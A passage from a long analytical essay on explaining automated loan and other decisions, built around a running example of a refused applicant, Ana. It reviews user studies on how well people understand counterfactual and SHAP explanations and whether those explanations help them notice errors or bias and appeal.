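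Weighting the errors by the lender's own standards shows that the evidence helped it. A lender with an 80% threshold in effect counts one default as four wrong refusals. On that scale, its losses fall from 120 to 95, although the evidence didn't help the 75 people who would have repaid.

The applicant still has to persuade the lender that the contract matters enough. The lender probably has no model that includes it, so the two sides have to negotiate. A full account of how the model reached 48 points wouldn't settle this, because explaining how a result arose is different from justifying it, as Górski argues.

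### Who chooses among the true explanations

Ana may never receive her best counterfactual, even though it exists. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that a firm that discloses only some factors must choose which ones, and that this gives it a new kind of power. For instance, a lender could tell someone how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate most profitable to the lender, without mentioning what a cheaper loan would require.

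The choice may also be a technical setting that nobody thinks of as a choice, such as the scale a program uses to compare changes in different inputs. Barocas and colleagues note that a year in a job might count as much as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. In Ana's case, the programmer had to choose a substitute scale for missed payments.

| Substitute for missed payments | Nearest change that gets Ana accepted | Distance |
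|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income of €38,000 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 |
| 2 | One missed payment instead of two, and an income of €30,500 | 1 ÷ 2 + 0.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.56 |

Both explanations are true, but only the one in the second row would alert her to the error. So whether she finds it may depend on a number that someone entered without thinking about her.

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind such explanations: a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do, different inputs can be put on one scale using only the spread of the data, the decision can be treated separately from the rest of the person's life, and the model behaves simply. The last assumption fails if, for example, the model changes before the person applies again, or rewards two to four years in a job but penalises five.

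Changes in real life also affect one another. If Ana takes a job paying €38,000 in another city, her years at an address drop to zero and her score is 76 − 30 + 0 = 46. The lender refuses her again, although its sentence was true. If she instead stays at her current address until she has been there for three years, €34,000 is enough, because 68 − 30 + 12 = 50. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests calculating changes in income together with changes in career, but the lender could do this for Ana only if it knew that the job meant moving.

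The lender would also need to warn Ana that she could lose the loan if she moves. The income sentence doesn't mention her address, so she may not know that her address matters. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons, and finds that nearly all existing methods give one type of sufficient reason. An income of €38,000 is sufficient for Ana if nothing else changes, but it isn't necessary. She can't learn from the sentence what else would have been enough.

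Barocas and colleagues want firms to at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty for firms to choose explanations in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Disclosing the method would let an expert see how the substitute number affected Ana's explanation, though it probably wouldn't help Ana.

### One person's explanation and many people's

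Counterfactuals are strongest when they reveal that a decision depended on something the law forbids. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a job applicant an employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change, but they argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race. It shows a fault in the decision about him, and he needs no rule of thumb about similar applicants. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections out of their analysis.

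A counterfactual is often only part of the case against a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would have helped him. He would still have had to show that his illness lowered the result and did not affect his work. Reports from earlier jobs could have supported this. Someone without such reports could receive the same explanation and have a much weaker case.

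Even Kenji's explanation doesn't show that the employer's model is biased against a group, because it covers only one combination of facts. Race might change the model's output only for people with his exact work history, or it might do so for thousands of applicants.

If Ana's lender tells a newcomer that five years at one address would have been enough for approval, the newcomer learns that time at an address counts, but not how many other newcomers this excludes or whether they repay less often.

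Several applicants could learn more by comparing explanations, even if the lender mentions only income. Suppose Ana meets two other applicants, and all three know what is in their files.

| Applicant | Missed payments on file | Years at address | Income the lender required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | €38,000 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | €23,000 |
| Carla | 0 | 5 | €15,000 |

Ana and Ben differ only in their number of missed payments, so two missed payments raise the required income by €15,000. Ben and Carla differ only in how long they have lived at their address, so four more years there lower it by €8,000. Someone who has just arrived in the country must therefore earn €20,000 more than an otherwise identical person who has lived at the same address for ten years, though none of the three explanations mentioned addresses.

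This is easy because the rule is a simple sum. A competitor could do the same calculation. With a complicated model, a consumer group would need many more explanations, and would have to consider that people who share theirs may not be typical. It would also need results from accepted applicants to compare acceptance rates. To find out whether the disadvantage is justified, it would need repayment data, which the lender has only for people it accepted.

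*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives a real example of what pooled results can prove. In 2023 iTutorGroup settled an age discrimination case with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for $365,000. Stewart attributes the settlement to evidence from many applicants, which showed that the company's hiring software systematically filtered out people over 55. By contrast, the defendant in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* (2016) could not verify his COMPAS score and lost.

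Stewart also surveyed 168 legal disputes over automated decisions. Some challengers had partial access, meaning they had the results or could infer a pattern from them, but had neither the inputs nor the model's logic. They won 56 of the 58 cases that had ended. Challengers without any such evidence won one of 11. Stewart warns that stronger cases are more likely to gain partial access, so the difference doesn't show that access caused the victories. Stewart also counted borderline challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, which may have widened the difference.

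### Enough to ask for a review

Acting alone, Ana can still answer that she doesn't need to prove the lender wrong before it looks at her file again. An explanation that proves only that there is a mistake somewhere nearby might meet Huang and Grote's lower standard of evidence, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that it can be a starting point.

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. The explanation looks odd to 30 of those 50, and to 190 of the 950 whom the lender rightly refused. If everyone who finds it odd asks for a review, the lender checks 220 files and finds 30 mistakes, or about one in every seven files. Checking refusals at random would find a mistake in about one file in twenty. A one-in-seven chance of error is far too low to reverse a decision automatically, but it may well justify having someone spend ten minutes on the file.

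This is the best defence of counterfactuals, but it depends on how often explanations look odd in practice to people the lender wrongly refused, compared with people it rightly refused. If the two rates were equal, a complaint would be no better than a random check. Freiesleben and colleagues suspect that an odd-looking explanation is a very weak sign of a wrong refusal, because most models make errors somewhere. Neither paper measures these rates.

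The defence also fails if the lender sends Ana only the sentence about income, which looks reasonable to her. Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to choose several counterfactuals themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the field and earlier disputes. Since a firm would limit the number of questions, the applicant could test the most likely errors first or spread the questions across topics.

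The applicant with the new job could ask about every input and still not find the mistake, because the contract is not one of the inputs. A case worker who had seen the lender refuse other people who had recently moved might think to ask why this applicant had moved.

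## How well people understand the explanations they get

Ana could misread an explanation from her lender even if it were true and relevant. Researchers usually test understanding by asking people to predict what a model will decide in new cases. Many also ask people how well they think they understand the model, but their answers often don't match how well they predict its decisions.

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

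### Predicting decisions from counterfactuals

Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 127 paid participants from the recruitment website Prolific. Participants saw an invented app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used how many units of alcohol the person drank, how long they spent drinking, their body weight, their gender, and whether their stomach was full.

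In the first phase, participants predicted the app's answer for 40 people and learned the correct answer after each prediction. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group read a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A third group read only that he was over the limit. In the second phase, everyone made 40 more predictions without feedback or explanations. At the end they rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app.

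| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half of the people in the examples were over the limit, so a participant who always answered "over" would have been right 50% of the time. Counterfactual explanations raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points compared with no explanation, or about two more correct answers in 40. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference between counterfactual and causal explanations was not.

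Participants predicted the app's answers about as well with causal explanations as with counterfactuals, but they were clearly less satisfied with the causal explanations and trusted the app less when given them. A lender that chose its explanations by asking customers which they liked would therefore learn little about which ones they understood.

The kind of fact made more difference than the kind of explanation. With practice, participants got better at cases that turned on gender or a full stomach, but not at cases that turned on drinks, weight or time, whether or not they had received explanations. In the examples, drinking time had 60 different values and weight had 36, while gender and stomach fullness each had two. Warren and colleagues think a fact may be harder to learn when it has more possible values.

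Lenders mostly record quantities, such as incomes and years. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to follow advice to move their credit score from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6. But a category such as "low income" would hide a wrongly recorded figure.

Warren and colleagues also describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Some participants received rules that contrasted the app's advice with an alternative, some contrasting examples, and some no explanation. Neither type of explanation helped people predict the right dose. But those who received rules thought they understood the app better, and they were also better at identifying which fact had determined its advice.

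That more limited skill could be enough to direct Ana to the right entry in her file.

### Better and worse alternatives

A counterfactual can describe a better or worse result than the real one. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) compared the two kinds in an online game with 161 participants. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six of each of five plants to feed a pack of aliens, trying to make the pack grow. They did not know that growth depended on only two of the plants. After every second round, one group saw a similar meal that would have worked better, another saw one that would have worked worse, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

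Players who saw better meals did best, and from the eighth round onwards they had significantly more aliens than every other group. Those who saw only worse meals did not significantly outperform players who saw no counterfactuals at all. All four groups gave similar ratings for how clear and usable the feedback was.

After the game, players had to say which plants mattered. Those who had seen better meals gave 6.6 correct answers out of 10 on average, and those who had seen worse ones gave 5.2. The group without counterfactuals scored 6.7, but this is probably too high because Kuhl and colleagues left out "I do not know" answers. Many players in this group gave that answer, so the remaining answers may have come from the best-informed players.

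A refused applicant normally receives the more helpful kind of counterfactual, which describes how to get a better result. But players in the experiment could improve by copying the suggested meal without knowing why it worked, so the experiment is better evidence that counterfactuals help with recourse than that they help people understand a model.

### Which counterfactuals people prefer

Many programs look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested whether people want that change. They asked 20 paid online workers to imagine 20 loan refusals and choose between two ways of getting each loan approved. One was the smaller change by the usual measure, and the other was a larger change that the researchers thought would be easier to make. Participants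 chose the smaller change in 63.81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Participants did not consistently prefer either option, for reasons they gave in their comments. One would rather move from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, though the researchers had assumed the opposite. Choudhury and colleagues therefore interviewed 41 people twice. In the first interview, participants made 25 choices, which a program used to estimate how hard each person found it to change each fact. In the second, they chose 80.2% of the time the option that fitted their personal estimates over the one that required the smallest change.

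The program multiplies each change by a personal weight before adding the changes up. An income of €38,000 is at distance 1 from Ana's file, and five years at her address is at distance 1.33. If Ana thinks raising her income is twice as hard as staying at her address, the weighted distances are 2 and 1.33, so the program would give her the explanation based on her years at the address.

Participants also had limits on how much they could change. One could not imagine raising their income by more than 20%, because that would take a new job. Choudhury and colleagues suggest letting applicants state such limits, so that the program leaves out any option beyond them.

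This would make advice more realistic, but it would rule out any mention of Ana's past payments, which she can't change. The participants had no reason to consider this drawback, because they were choosing what to do next and had no file of their own to check.

People who create their own counterfactuals make meaningful changes rather than the smallest possible ones. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) showed people handwritten digits and doodles that a program had misidentified, and asked them to alter the images to explain the mistake. People made larger changes that brought the image closer to a typical example of the right answer.

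Pictures are very different from loan files, but a lender that explained refusals in this way would compare Ana with a typical accepted applicant, who has probably never missed a payment. She would then be more likely to learn about the two missed payments than if the lender told her only about the nearest change.

### Charts that even specialists misread

Feature attributions often come as charts. A common method, SHAP, takes the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. For example, if 32% of borrowers default on average, the chart might show that having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's estimated risk by 7 percentage points.

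Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Each received a tutorial and charts either from SHAP or from a simpler model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The researchers asked what the scores in the charts meant. For charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6% of participants described the scores accurately and another 16.4% described them partly accurately. More than half did not understand the scores at all, often mistaking them for the model's prediction or the correct answer.

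Participants read the simpler model's charts more accurately, which supports Rudin's argument for building models that people can read. But these participants were specialists who had a tutorial, and a bank customer who received the same chart without help would probably do no better.

Access to interpretability tools may even reduce understanding. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 119 practitioners. Those with access to the tools were 17% less accurate about the data and the model, and spent a fifth as long on the task. The researchers explain this by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

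### Confidence that falls after a test

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), people without technical training used SHAP explanations in a lending task. They acted as private lenders and saw a table of loan applications with the model's estimate of each applicant's risk. The colour of each cell showed whether the fact in it had raised or lowered the estimate. The model used only seven facts, all categorical, and participants could enter invented applicants to see its predictions.

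Forty people took part in supervised video calls, and 107 worked alone online. After exploring the table, they wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw their results. During the study, they also rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

| When they rated their understanding | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
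| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations at first made the online group feel that they understood more. By the end, 72% of the online group and 63% of the supervised group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The online group's final average rating was also lower than before they had seen any explanations.

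Both groups learned something about the model, but less than they thought. The supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. The test was hard, since six of the questions asked people to pick the right one of five risk bands, and they typically missed by only about one band.

Almost anyone might lower their rating after a poor test result, and Chromik and colleagues had no comparison group that took the test without explanations. The supervised group provides better evidence of overconfidence, because nearly half of its members lowered their rating after trying to write down how the model worked, before they had answered a question or seen a result.

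A lender could use the same exercise. If it asked Ana to explain in her own words why it had refused her, she might realize that she couldn't, and ask for more information.

### What legal experts made of a loan refusal

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on the GDPR to judge explanations of a loan refusal. Nine experts answered a questionnaire as if they were the bank's own legal adviser, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. Each expert considered a SHAP chart of the model's overall behaviour and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules.

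They generally found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand. They judged the overall chart the worst, partly because it contained nothing about a customer's own case. One expert said the chart of an individual decision was "too difficult for me". A small majority thought customers could use the counterfactuals to contest the decision, but most did not think customers could use them to check whether it was lawful and fair.

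One expert praised the counterfactuals because "the consumer is empowered to verify that their data are entered correctly". The applicant's recorded data appeared beside the counterfactuals, and may have been much of what made this verification possible. Another expert thought customers who received the SHAP chart could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation, much as people in the FTC's study disputed entries in their credit reports.

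Each expert judged two refusals, one of a customer the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one of a customer it had wrongly rated as high-risk. Their answers hardly differed between the two. The questions were about the quality of the explanations, so this doesn't show that the experts overlooked the mistake. One expert said they needed to know how the model worked, whatever the outcome.

In the questionnaire, the experts did not indicate that any of the explanations conflicted with the bank's interests, such as its intellectual property, but some of them did see conflicts when interviewed. If the questionnaire answers are right, a bank could tell customers much more than that they were refused, without endangering its secrets. But these are the opinions of a few specialists, only four of whom saw the rules, and State and colleagues did not test how well they understood what they read.

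Several experts wanted plain text instead of charts. A language model could write it, or Ana could ask a chatbot to interpret her refusal, but neither would supply facts that the lender had left out. A chatbot that saw only the sentence about an income of €38,000 could explain it fluently without knowing about the missed payments. It would help her more by telling her to request her file. A test of whether such text improves understanding should ask readers to predict decisions, because a clear paragraph could easily raise their confidence more than their knowledge.

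### Three recurring misreadings

Some people mistake a pattern in a model for a cause in the world. Kaur and colleagues deliberately replaced the ages of one in ten high earners with 38 in some income data, so their model predicted unusually high incomes at that age. One data scientist saw the peak, could not explain it, and still concluded that it "makes sense". Another participant, looking at charts that this change had not affected, decided that widowed people earn more because they inherit assets. A reader who invents a reason for a pattern has no motive to question it. Similarly, the applicant who moved for a permanent job might accept that moving makes people unreliable, and never mention the contract.

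Other people mistake a statement about one case for a general rule. One participant in Chromik and colleagues' study decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of the other facts, then found an applicant who did not fit that rule. Participants said they found it hard to know when to generalise.

Suppose Ana tells Ben, before he applies, that the lender wants an income of €38,000. The lender's explanation to her was true only for someone with her file. Ben earns €25,000 and might decide not to apply, although someone with his file needs only €23,000.

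A third mistake is to assume that the listed factors are the only ones. One participant in the lending task concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, and missed that another factor, such as gender, also affected the result. The table contributed slightly to this mistake by leaving out effects smaller than one percentage point.

Ana could make the same mistake with a US-style notice that lists missed payments and length of residence. She might think her income doesn't count, have the false entries removed, and then take a part-time job that pays €20,000. Her new score would be 40 + 4 = 44, and the lender would refuse her again. The notice left out her income only because it had compared well with the incomes of people who just passed.

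A lender could prevent some of these misreadings by stating that the €38,000 applies only to her current file, that other factors also count, and that the points reflect a statistical pattern. These statements would not reveal any of the model's weights. But they would have to be short and prominent, since even data scientists who had been given a tutorial misread their charts.

### Paid volunteers and refused applicants

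None of the participants in these experiments had just been refused a loan. Warren and colleagues paid participants £2.61 for about 28 minutes, and the participants had no personal interest in whether John was over the limit. Kuhl and colleagues had players feed aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and they acknowledge that failing to feed the aliens had few consequences for the players. Chromik and colleagues put participants in the lender's position and required the online group to have at least an undergraduate degree.

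A real applicant has more reason to pay attention than a study participant, but it isn't clear how much that would help. In Chromik and colleagues' study, supervised participants explored the explanations for 9.8 minutes on average and online participants for 3.8 minutes, yet the supervised group answered only slightly more questions correctly. The two groups also differed in age and education, so the comparison is rough.

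Applicants also get less practice than participants in the alcohol experiment, who saw 40 cases and were given the correct answer after each. Ana sees one decision and may never learn whether it was right. A single letter from a lender may therefore help less than the counterfactuals in that experiment, which had a small benefit.

However, the experiments mostly tested whether people could predict a model's decisions about strangers. Ana doesn't need to do that to recognise a payment she made on time. Poor results on such tests matter more for people whose file is correct but who were judged by a faulty rule, such as the applicant with the new job.

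## Whether people notice errors and bias, and whether they object

Understanding her lender's model would help Ana only if she then noticed a problem and acted on it. Researchers who test explanations measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people trust the model, whether they notice its mistakes, and whether they act on what they notice. Ana might trust her lender more after a courteous explanation but never notice the two false payments. Or she might notice them and decide that a dispute isn't worth the trouble.

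*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) discusses experiments on people who make decisions with advice from an AI system. Explanations may make people more confident and make the system seem more useful, but they do not necessarily improve decisions. In many studies, people given explanations were worse at judging when to rely on the system. Greater trust is therefore poor evidence that people have become better at catching mistakes.

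### A visible formula and an overpriced flat

People who want the whole rule disclosed expect that seeing it will help others find its faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), with four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of flats in New York with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the model's price estimate, but only some participants saw the model's formula. The formula used either all eight facts or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area.

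The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the estimate, making it far too high. This is a model error, because the facts about the flat were correct.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. But people who saw a formula, short or long, corrected the estimate for the three-bathroom flat less than those who saw no formula. The model helped people estimate the prices of ordinary flats, but people without a model came closer to the true price of a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom flat.

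Participants who saw the two-fact formula were a quarter of a point more confident in the model's estimates, on a five-point scale, than those who saw the eight-fact model without its formula. But both groups followed the estimates equally closely.

The second experiment used prices a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the United States, and produced the same pattern. In the third, participants estimated the price of every flat before they learned there was a model. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the mistake about as well as people who did not.

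Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible reasons for the difference. The first was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's estimate before giving their own. Those who knew the formula correctly guessed that the model's estimate would be high, and their own estimates may have stayed close to that guess. The second was information overload, since people busy with a formula may not notice that a one-bedroom flat has three bathrooms.

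The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people who saw the formula still did worse, which supports the explanation that the formula overloaded them with information. Half of the participants received a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who got the warning corrected the model more than those who didn't, and seeing the formula made no significant difference among them.

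Something similar could happen to Ana. If her lender printed its points table beside her file, she might check that 60 − 30 + 4 makes 34 and feel reassured, without asking where the 30 came from. Unlike the participants, she knows the true facts, but the lender could still easily ask her to confirm her data before showing her the score or the rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest asking people for their own estimate first and showing them the formula only if they request it.

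### Errors that someone has already found

Another approach is to design explanations specifically for mistakes. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, did this for a model that forecasts monthly sales at the shops of Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer. About 4% of its forecasts were badly wrong. For each one, a program varied the inputs at random, kept the versions that would have produced a reasonable forecast, and reported each input's typical range in those versions. In one case the shop had 226 staff and the range was 95 to 153, so a reader could see that the model forecast poorly for an unusually large shop.

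In a study of 75 company employees and people from the University of Amsterdam, 44 participants received explanations of a model's forecasts. When they used the explanations to judge whether a forecast would be badly wrong, 84.1% of their answers were correct. When they had to say how the inputs would need to change to produce a reasonable forecast, 75% were correct. They felt that they understood the model's large errors better than the 31 people without explanations did, but they did not trust the model significantly more or less.

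The program needs the actual sales figures to calculate its ranges, so it can explain a mistake only after someone has found it. The 84.1% is therefore not evidence of success at detecting errors. Ana's lender would have trouble using such a program because the lender refused her and will never observe whether she would have repaid.

Even with ranges calculated in hindsight, unusual inputs are a weak sign of a mistake. The five most important inputs were all outside their ranges for 48% of the bad forecasts and 24% of the reasonable ones. If 40 of 1,000 forecasts were bad, an alarm based on this sign would go off for about 19 bad forecasts and 230 reasonable ones, so only about one alarm in 13 would be for a bad forecast.

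Lucic and colleagues first tried LIME, but the factors it ranked highest were nearly the same whether the model was right or wrong. Advertising costs, for example, made up 18.8% of the top-five factors for bad forecasts and 18.7% for reasonable ones. Employees who tested these explanations could not understand questions about errors.

A US notice of principal reasons has a similar weakness. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason both to someone it rightly refused and to the applicant who moved for a permanent job, and neither can tell from the notice whether the refusal was correct.

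### Cues that nobody mentioned

Some models learn to rely on an irrelevant cue. For instance, a model might judge an X-ray partly by a tag showing which hospital took it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 200 people assessed models that identified dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a model before. Some of the models were sound, and others relied on an irrelevant cue that the researchers had planted. The researchers warned only one of two groups that such cues might be present.

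Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". They received a heat map of the parts of the picture that mattered, scores for named concepts such as stripes, the training pictures that had influenced the model most, or no explanation. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
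|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people without a warning, because none led them to reject the faulty model. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected it.

That conclusion may be a little harsh. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. That drop wouldn't justify withdrawing a model, but it might justify asking for a review, which is all that Huang and Grote require. But the training pictures made people equally doubtful about both models, and people who had a warning but no explanation preferred the faulty model, which suggests that small differences in this table may mean little.

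Heat maps can also raise false alarms. When the researchers put a hospital tag on X-rays, the heat maps tended to highlight the tag even when the model ignored it. A loan applicant given a similar explanation might complain about a fact that played no part in the decision. When the planted cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, heat maps and concept scores were unreliable even for someone who knew what to look for.

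*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues. It proposes a score for how well explanation methods can reveal these cues. A high score would mean that the explanation contains the cue, but a person would still have to notice it.

The applicant with the new job is in the same position as the participants who received no warning. A lender could warn the applicant in one sentence, such as "We count how long you have lived at your address, so tell us if you moved for work." This would reveal that the lender considers time at an address, but not how much weight that factor carries.

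### When the explanation mentions race

People may be better at spotting bias, since they already know that some facts, such as race, should not count. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 US crowdworkers to judge how fairly software had predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The researchers trained one model on the original Broward County records, in which being African American raised the predicted risk. They trained another on adjusted records that removed most of this effect. Each participant saw predictions from one of the models with one of four kinds of explanation:

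| Kind | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs showing how much each fact counted |
| Demographic | How often people in each category had reoffended or not |
| What-if | The changes to this defendant's facts that would reverse the prediction |
| Similar cases | How often people with the same facts had the predicted outcome |

Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7, including two that could depend on the defendant's race. Participants rated the model trained on the original records as less fair, and also rated predictions that depended on race lower than the others. The what-if sentences and similar cases, which concern one defendant, made the difference between predictions more visible than the two general descriptions did.

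The what-if sentence exposed the problem most directly, for example by saying that Nolan would have received a low-risk prediction if he had been Caucasian. But it lowered the biased model's fairness ratings only among participants who already thought that using race was unfair, and a third of participants considered it fair or had no firm view. Dodge and colleagues found the what-if sentence's particular advantage only after they accounted for these views, so this result is less certain than the others.

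A fairness rating therefore reflects both what someone has noticed and what they think is acceptable. A participant could read that race had reversed a prediction, understand it, and not mind. In a real case, Nolan's right to object would depend on the law, regardless of whether onlookers were troubled.

The experiment also made the bias much easier to see than it would normally be. The researchers found just 23 people whose prediction would have been reversed by a change of race, and 992 whose prediction would not. If all of them received what-if sentences, only about one in 44 would read anything about race, although the same biased model had assessed everyone. One participant who received what-if sentences about this model called the reasoning "so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair". The what-if sentence was probably true, but it could not have shown the participant how the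 model treated anyone else.

### Bias through a stand-in

Firms can leave race and sex out of a model and still produce much the same bias through other facts. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared bias based directly on gender with bias through a related fact. Crowdworkers predicted whether people would repay small loans on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each borrower's gender, while others saw the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

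Participants judged ten borrowers, five women and five men. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact counted towards the model's prediction. The researchers then told participants that the model favoured one group, and told some of them how closely each university was associated with gender. Participants then judged ten more borrowers.

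The chart helped people notice the bias when it showed gender, but not when it showed only the university. In both cases, people who had the chart followed the model's biased predictions more, and their own decisions became less fair. So some participants recognised that the model was unfair to women and still followed its predictions.

Facts about the model as a whole worked better. When the bias came from the university, people became more aware of it if they learned both that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. Telling them only about the bias also worked if they had the chart. They then predicted more often that borrowers from the disadvantaged group would repay. Some of this improvement may have come simply from raising the subject, because the researchers did not mention fairness until after the first ten borrowers.

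In Ana's case, length of residence could be a stand-in of this kind. An explanation that lists "length of residence" gives a newcomer the same kind of information as the university chart. The lender could add the missing facts without disclosing that a year at an address is worth 4 points. It could publish how often it accepts newcomers and how much less time they have usually spent at their address than other applicants.

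People may also react to a sensitive word whether or not the model is unfair. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues describe an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations that highlighted protected facts made a model seem less fair. People who thought it less fair overrode it more often, even when this made the decisions less fair. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, and people kept doing so after losing access to the model.

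A firm could avoid complaints by keeping sensitive words out of its explanations without changing the model. A fair model whose explanations included sex as a factor might attract more complaints than an unfair one whose explanations included only the person's university.

### The person who hears the objection

If Ana objects, someone has to take her objection seriously. Huang and Grote expect counterfactuals to help here, but the people who review decisions may not see how counterfactuals are relevant.

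Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, interviewed eight sitting judges in two US states. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool that informs decisions about releasing defendants before trial. The judges read invented cases with the tool's recommendation, thought aloud, and made a decision. They then saw counterfactuals, such as what the tool would have recommended if the defendant had one fewer previous conviction, and could change their decisions.

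The counterfactuals changed none of the judges' decisions. At first the judges mistook them for real changes in the defendant's record, even though the researchers had given the judges a tutorial and checked their understanding. Once they realised that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, explaining that their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Even after further coaching, they did not consider what the counterfactuals revealed about the tool, such as how much a recommendation depended on a single old conviction.

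Eight judges are too few to represent the profession, and they reviewed a recommendation in a study, where no defendant argued that it was wrong. Yacoby and colleagues think legal training may explain the judges' response, since judges are used to asking what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, not if the defendant had been a different person.

Ana would probably do better with such a reviewer than someone complaining about a faulty rule. If she says she never missed a payment, the reviewer can check that claim and correct her record without thinking about hypothetical people. A newcomer who argues that five more years at an address would have reversed the refusal is asking the reviewer to draw a conclusion about the model, which these judges did not do.

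### Fewer appeals, but which ones?

Explanations may also discourage people from objecting. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release from November, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants rated how likely they were to appeal on a seven-point scale.

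| Explanation | Average intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

By contrast, trust rose when participants received an explanation. Their confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute most of this increase to the explanation making people feel that the court treated them with more respect.

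Courts might welcome this result, since hopeless appeals cost time and money. But it matters whether the people who no longer want to appeal had a good case. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rulings are wrong, and that without explanations people appeal against 60 of these and 360 of the others. Explanations then cut the total from 420 appeals to 300. Either of the following could have happened:

| | Appeals against 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against 900 right rulings | Justified share of all appeals |
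|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 360 | 14% |
| Explanations help people judge their case | 55 | 245 | 18% |
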